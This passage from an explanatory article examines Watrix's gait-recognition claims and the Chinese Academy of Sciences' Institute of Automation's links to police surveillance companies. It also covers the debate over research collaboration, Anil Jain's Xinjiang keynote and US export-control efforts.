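That concession appears in a 2019 South China Morning Post article, *Chinese police test gait-recognition technology from AI start-up Watrix that identifies people*. By then, Huang said, police in Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing had run trials, and Watrix was helping with investigations such as tracking suspects from the scene of a robbery. The company had just released version 2.0, which it said could analyse live camera feeds across a very large city. "Trials" is probably the safest word for the police use documented so far, because the detailed account comes from Watrix, which sells the system. Stoff and Tiffert also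 cite an article in the state newspaper Global Times that describes a system that could follow a person through tens of thousands of cameras, but the article doesn't establish that any city ran the system on that scale.

A live search also needs a gallery of known walks. Huang told the South China Morning Post that China had about 300,000 wanted criminals at large, but that Watrix's database covered those "with a prior gait record". Police may have a photograph of a fugitive but no video of them walking. Stoff and Tiffert found that Watrix was building gait databases for what it called "personnel gait big data platforms". Such databases would matter more for surveillance than CASIA-B does, because they could link walks to names.

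Huang also described uses for gait analysis outside policing. It could alert nursing home staff when someone fell, help hospitals diagnose neurological problems, and support physiotherapy and sports training. Some of these uses don't require the software to identify the person. Watrix also sells industrial inspection technology. In 2019 it was discussing contracts with security companies in five countries, including Singapore, India and the Netherlands.

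### Nvidia's chips and Watrix's recent work

*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that the American chipmaker Nvidia posted about Watrix on the Chinese social network WeChat in 2022. The post said that Watrix and another surveillance firm, GEOAI, were using Nvidia's chips to train patrol drones and systems that identify people by their walk. Nvidia told the Associated Press that those relationships had ended, that it doesn't make surveillance systems or software, and that it doesn't work with police in China. This reply is compatible with the post, since a company can supply chips for a surveillance product without building it or dealing with its end users.

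Watrix is still active in gait research. It sponsored the 2025 contest and provided the software that cut the silhouettes out of the videos. Huang was still publishing under the company's name in September 2026.

### Where the 94% and 96% come from

Huang told the Associated Press in 2018 that Watrix's software was 94% accurate, which he said was not as good as face recognition but good enough to sell. In 2019 he told the South China Morning Post that accuracy "at the laboratory level" exceeded 96%. Neither article names a test, a dataset or anyone outside the company who checked the figures.

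They look like scores for normal walking on CASIA-B. Chao and colleagues list 94.1% on that test for a 2017 method that Huang and Tan co-authored, and GaitSet's 95.0% came out in the same month as Huang's interview with the Associated Press. The match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the 94% describes people walking normally in front of fixed cameras, with only 50 candidates to choose from. Such a score may mean little elsewhere, since GaitSet's accuracy falls from 95.0% on CASIA-B to 46.3% on GREW.

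### False alarms in a city-wide search

Even if the 96% figure were correct, police couldn't use it to work out how many innocent people the system would flag, because that depends on the false match rate. To take invented numbers, suppose the system wrongly accepts one comparison in 100,000, the police have gait records for 1,000 wanted people, and cameras record a million walks a day.

The system then makes a billion comparisons a day (1,000 × 1,000,000) and raises about 10,000 false alarms. If ten wanted people walk past the cameras and the system recognises eight of them, officers get about 1,250 false alarms for every correct match. With records for all 300,000 fugitives, there would be three million false alarms a day. To reduce false alarms to ten a day with the shorter list, the false match rate would have to be one in 100 million.

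Police could reduce the burden by checking faces as well, as Huang suggested, but only where the cameras can see them. They could also search much less footage. Suppose detectives compare a clip of one robber with 5,000 walks recorded by nearby cameras in the following hour. At the same invented rate, they would expect one false alarm in every 20 such searches. Matching is also easier over short periods, because a suspect who passes a second camera 20 minutes after the robbery is probably still wearing the same coat.

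## The dispute over CASIA's ties to state surveillance

Stoff and Tiffert published the most detailed criticism of CASIA in December 2021, focusing on Watrix and four other companies. They argue that CASIA does valuable medical research but also helps the Chinese state watch its people, and that foreign partners can't be sure they are supporting only the medical work. Stoff had spent 18 years in the US government, most recently on protecting sensitive technology, and Tiffert is a historian of modern China. They want Washington to restrict exports to CASIA and stop funding researchers who work with it.

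### Counting the papers

Stoff and Tiffert collected 493 papers from CNKI, a Chinese research database, and 744 English-language papers from Dimensions, an international one. All were published between 2014 and 2020 and had an author from CASIA. The English-language papers also had a co-author or funder in the United States.

In the Chinese set, they found 19 papers (4%) that they thought clearly supported public security and surveillance. In the US set, they counted 48 joint papers (6%) about surveillance or biometrics and 289 (39%), six times as many, that credited funding from the US National Institutes of Health and dealt with medicine or neuroscience.

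Some of the 19 have a clear connection to policing. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, funded a paper on counting people in crowds. Researchers from the ministry's forensic institute co-wrote a survey of video evidence. CASIA's Tan Tieniu and someone at the ministry's police university co-wrote a survey of research on estimating which way a head is facing.

But at least five of the 19 are hard to see as surveillance research. Two are about aligning lung images, and made the list because some co-authors worked for a company that grew out of a police research institute. Another, with a co-author at a People's Armed Police hospital, is about a fluorescent dye used in medical imaging. A fourth, with a co-author at Huawei, is about deep learning and the brain. The fifth describes a way to spot birds' nests on overhead railway wires. Stoff and Tiffert counted it because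 a co-author came from a "smart city" research centre, and because they saw potential surveillance uses for software trained on pictures from trains.

They made no technical assessment of the papers, so they can't say whether the police could use the results. The count could also be too low, since sensitive work may never reach a public database. The website of CASIA's pattern recognition laboratory, NLPR, lists a 2016 national award for a project whose title is partly replaced by asterisks. The figure of 48 is also rough because the search terms included "gait recognition" and "video surveillance", but also "landmark" and "localization", which are common in robotics and medical imaging.

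Stoff and Tiffert closely read a sample of the joint papers and concede that, out of context, none of those they discuss would "raise red flags". But a 2019 paper by Tan, colleagues at CASIA and researchers at a US university seems to be an exception. It describes a platform for large-scale visual surveillance that detects pedestrians, recognises them again on other cameras and labels them with 72 visual attributes. The other papers deal with more general problems, such as keeping track of several similar-looking objects as they cross paths.

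### The police business of four more companies

The evidence about companies is more direct. The table summarizes Stoff and Tiffert's account of the four firms other than Watrix, as of 2021.

| Company | Tie to CASIA | Police business | Who reports the police business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vistek | CASIA is an investor, and Tan is a key inventor | Video analysis, face recognition, prison monitoring, anti-terrorism work in Xinjiang | The company |
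| IrisKing | CASIA founded it, and Tan is its chairman | Iris system for police in Zhengzhou, iris database work for Beijing police | The company |
| IriStar | Its founder is also a professor at NLPR, and Tan is an inventor | Long-range iris and face recognition for police and border inspection | The company |
| ViSystem | CASIA is a shareholder and shares a laboratory with it | Video forensics, including software that compares people in footage with a library of suspects | The company, and a police news site for the laboratory |

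IrisKing is the clearest case of research becoming a police product. The company says its core technology came from twenty years of work at NLPR under Tan. If so, methods, people and ownership all passed from CASIA to a police supplier. IrisKing also says it helped police in Zhengzhou build an iris system with capacity for 10 million records, though the police may have enrolled far fewer people.

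Vistek's claim about Xinjiang is the most serious and one of the least well supported. It comes from the company's website, which showed its text as images that search engines couldn't read. The site became inaccessible from the United States while Stoff and Tiffert were writing their report. They cite no contract or police document to support the claim. Vistek had a commercial reason to exaggerate, although falsely advertising work for China's security agencies would be risky there.

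The evidence for ViSystem's laboratory is stronger. In 2013 China Police Net, a website run by the Ministry of Public Security, reported that ViSystem, CASIA, the ministry's evidence centre and the Beijing police's forensic centre had set up a joint laboratory for video investigation. Still, Stoff and Tiffert overstate the link by describing all five companies as direct spin-offs of CASIA's research. ViSystem is a subsidiary of Hisign, a large biometrics company that sells mainly to police, prosecutors and anti-terrorism agencies, and the size of CASIA's stake is unknown. Neither ViSystem nor IriStar appears in Stoff and Tiffert's own list of 38 companies in which CASIA's investment arm holds a stake, which also includes medical firms, a marine technology company and a maker of gas springs.

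The strongest evidence of police work concerns CASIA itself rather than these companies. In December 2019 CASIA announced on its website that its iris team had won an award in a Ministry of Public Security contest. The team had worked with police in Beijing and Jilin province on a hand-held device for officers that reads identity cards, irises, faces and fingerprints. CASIA was therefore helping to develop police equipment, though the award doesn't show how widely officers used the device.

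### Tan Tieniu

Tan connects most of these organisations. He received his doctorate from Imperial College London in 1989 and later became a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Hong Kong Baptist University's *IAPR/IEEE Winter School on Biometrics 2018*. He returned to China in 1998 and led both NLPR and CASIA. He was a chairman, inventor, scientist or shareholder at four of the five companies, but Stoff and Tiffert found no mention of these roles in his official biographies.

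Tan also led research with an explicit security purpose. One project, on understanding video for security surveillance, won a national award in 2011. Another ran from 2012 to 2016, and Stoff and Tiffert translate part of its title as "public security purposes". Its purpose is more ambiguous, because the Chinese phrase, *gonggong anquan*, often means public safety in general, including accidents and disasters, while the usual word for the police is *gong'an*.

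In December 2016 the Chinese government made Tan a deputy director of its liaison office in Hong Kong. In July 2021 the US Treasury sanctioned him for his part in the crackdown on the city's freedoms. The sanctions do not cover CASIA and were not imposed over biometrics. Stoff and Tiffert consider it significant that Beijing chose a surveillance expert for the post between two waves of protest. That is speculation, since Tan was also a senior scientific administrator and they give no evidence that he worked on surveillance in Hong Kong.

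### Can CASIA's research be separated from policing?

Stoff and Tiffert argue that there are no "safe zones" where useful research would be secure from misuse, even if some papers don't look suspicious. They note that researchers at CASIA belong to several groups at once, so what they learn on one project can help with another. Some of the NLPR scientists behind joint papers on tracking and face recognition, for example, were also members of the academy's centre for brain science. The state can demand researchers' results and data whatever they want, and the institute already works with the police.

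Stoff and Tiffert therefore judge the partner as well as the project. University ethics boards mostly protect the people who take part in a study, so a project that improves tracking software may need no review if it has no direct participants. Stoff and Tiffert want boards to review such projects when the partner is in an authoritarian country, and to ask where any biometric data came from, whether people had consented and what the partner might do with the results.

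The argument establishes a risk, but it doesn't show that anyone has misused the joint research. Stoff and Tiffert don't trace any of the 744 papers to a police product. They also found no direct evidence of surveillance research at CASIA's Brainnetome Center, which maps the brain to help treat neurological and psychiatric disorders. The Chinese state's power to demand data isn't specific to CASIA, so treating it as reason enough to stop would mean giving up most scientific work with China. CASIA's work with the police does set it apart, but that work is much better documented for biometrics than for brain research.

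Defenders of collaboration can also point out that joint papers are public. A police supplier can read them whether or not an American helped write them, just as any company could follow the method CASIA published for training face recognition on web photographs. Ending a collaboration withholds only what isn't in the papers, such as unpublished code, advice, student training and the prestige of a foreign partner. Withholding these could still matter a lot in surveillance research. In medicine, ending collaboration would slow work that might help patients, and Stoff and Tiffert accept that restrictions could hold back global science.

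Under a narrower rule, US institutions would have refused to work with CASIA only on identifying and tracking people. They would have given up roughly 48 of the 744 papers and kept the 289 from health research. Stoff and Tiffert reject that kind of division, but their figures seem to support it better than they support a complete break.

Democratic governments also use biometric technology and take advice from the people who develop it. Anil Jain, a leading biometrics researcher at Michigan State University, has served on the US Defense Science Board, according to his George Mason University profile. This makes it hard to argue that biometric research for a government is wrong in itself. But the objection to CASIA is about what Chinese police do with the technology and how little anyone outside the state can do to stop them.

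Researchers in the field are divided. The journal Nature surveyed 480 of them in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*. About 71% said that face recognition research on vulnerable groups is or may be unethical even with consent, and more than 40% wanted a ban on using face recognition for real-time mass surveillance. But most were fairly comfortable with its use in police forensics and airport identity checks.

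### Anil Jain's speech in Xinjiang

Jain became the best-known example in this debate. In August 2018 he gave a keynote speech at the Chinese Conference on Biometric Recognition in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. That same month, members of a United Nations human rights panel compared the region to a "massive internment camp". Coda Story's *Influential US scientist under fire for Xinjiang links* (2019) brought the criticism together. Toby Walsh, an artificial intelligence professor in Sydney, told Coda Story he would have turned the invitation down. Darren Byler, a specialist on Xinjiang, said that by then nearly all major news outlets had reported on the camps and the forced collection of biometric data. He thought Xinjiang University's hosting of the event made it worse, because police had arrested its Uyghur president the year before.

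The conference also included papers by police researchers. An earlier Coda Story article describes one by Ministry of Public Security researchers on stopping people from fooling police iris scanners. The researchers noted that Xinjiang had begun collecting irises in 2017. Another paper, by researchers at Xinjiang Police College and Xinjiang University, was about finding text related to "extreme religion" hidden in images.

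CASIA was involved in the Urumqi conference, but the extent of its involvement is uncertain. Coda Story says only that two government-backed AI research bodies organised the conference. Sun Zhenan, one of the CASIA researchers behind the iris databases, co-edited its proceedings, *Biometric Recognition* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2018). CASIA was also regularly involved in the series. It was a joint organiser in 2014, according to that year's China Biometric Conference call for papers. The Chinese Conference on Biometric Recognition's *CCBR2019* records that CASIA's biometrics centre, CRIPAC, organised the next conference after Urumqi with a university in Hunan. CASIA may well have been one of the two organisers in Urumqi, but these facts don't prove it.

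Jain did not respond to Coda Story. The closest he has come to a reply is a 2020 comment to Nature, quoted by Biometric Update, that people shouldn't let bad actions "curtail scientific exchange". He was discussing research ethics and may not have had Urumqi in mind. The comment would not fully answer Byler, because scientists can exchange ideas without giving a keynote speech in a city where the police are collecting biometric data by force. Few people would object on those grounds to the same speech in Beijing.

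Jain remained involved in Chinese biometrics after the criticism, giving a lecture, *Biometrics* (Jain, 2026), at a winter school in Shenzhen in January 2026. CASIA helped organise the 2018 winter school there, according to Hong Kong Baptist University.

### Replies from partners and Chinese officials

Other participants in the Urumqi conference gave short, general replies to Coda Story. Microsoft, whose researcher Gang Hua also gave a speech, said it was not working with the Chinese government on surveillance projects. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, which employed another speaker, said its staff regularly presented at international conferences. Springer Nature, which published the proceedings, called the conference a platform for open discussion of research. None justified holding the event in Xinjiang.

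Neither CASIA nor the companies appear to have responded publicly to the Hoover report. The closest thing to a defence is a line Stoff and Tiffert quote from the website of one of CASIA's biometrics centres, which gives the centre's purpose as ensuring "the safety of the country, society and individuals in the information age". Some researchers in China discuss the problems openly. *Overview of biometrics research* (2021), a review in a Chinese journal, acknowledges that biometrics raises questions of privacy, ethics and law that affect the public, and calls for more trustworthy systems.

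Chinese officials have defended the policing of Xinjiang in general. Biometric Update's *Chinese government defends biometric surveillance in Xinjiang saying 13,000 terrorism arrests made* covers a 2019 government paper that presents the crackdown as a response to violent extremism. That number of arrests doesn't show that mass collection of faces and irises was necessary or that the people arrested were terrorists. Biometric Update's *Chinese government and biometrics suppliers respond to U.S. Entity List expansion* reports that when the United States restricted exports to another group of Chinese biometrics firms in 2020, the Foreign Ministry accused it of interfering in China's affairs. CloudWalk, one of the firms, said it followed strict ethical standards and local laws. Obeying local law is a weak assurance from a company that supplies the police if the law permits the surveillance critics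 object to.

### Attempts to restrict exports

Stoff and Tiffert asked the US Commerce Department to put CASIA, its laboratories and the five companies on the Entity List, along with Hisign, ViSystem's parent. US firms would then need a licence to export to them, and Commerce would normally refuse it.

Eleven Republican senators took up part of the proposal on 15 December 2021. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2021), they asked Commerce to list Vistek, IrisKing, IriStar, Watrix and ViSystem. They left out Hisign and CASIA itself, even though they complained that US policy paid too little attention to Chinese research institutions. Commerce does not appear to have replied publicly, and it is unclear whether CASIA or any of the six companies is on the list now.

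Commerce did add a similarly named institute, the Shenyang Institute of Automation, to the Entity List. George Mason University (2022) told its staff that the listing would apply from 30 June 2022. Both institutes belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but they are separate organisations and the listing does not cover CASIA.

Hisign came up again in July 2025, in a letter to the FBI from the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025). The FBI had certified biometric devices from 32 Chinese companies, including Hisign, as meeting its standards for image quality. The committee's leaders feared that buyers would take certification as a sign that the products were safe. They marked Hisign as having ties to Chinese intelligence or police, working on state surveillance and having sanctioned partners, but the only details they gave were partnerships with Huawei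 and the computer maker Inspur. They mentioned that another company, Hikvision, was on the Entity List but didn't mention this about Hisign, which suggests that Hisign wasn't on it at the time.

Government purchasing records are a better test of these companies' police business than their websites. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington research organisation C4ADS, uses such records to examine surveillance projects in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Its executive summary names Hikvision and Uniview as major manufacturers of the equipment but doesn't name any company linked to CASIA. This suggests that the CASIA companies weren't among the dominant suppliers in those regions, but they may still have made sales there, since a summary would probably leave out smaller suppliers.

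Hikvision and Uniview remain major suppliers despite US sanctions, and Kondi concludes that export controls become less effective as China's own industry grows. Putting the CASIA companies on the Entity List might therefore do little to stop Chinese police from buying their products, though it could make it harder for the companies to get US components. Listing CASIA would not by itself end joint research, because US export rules generally don't apply to published results, so the proposal to withdraw federal research money would probably affect American scientists more than the Entity List would.
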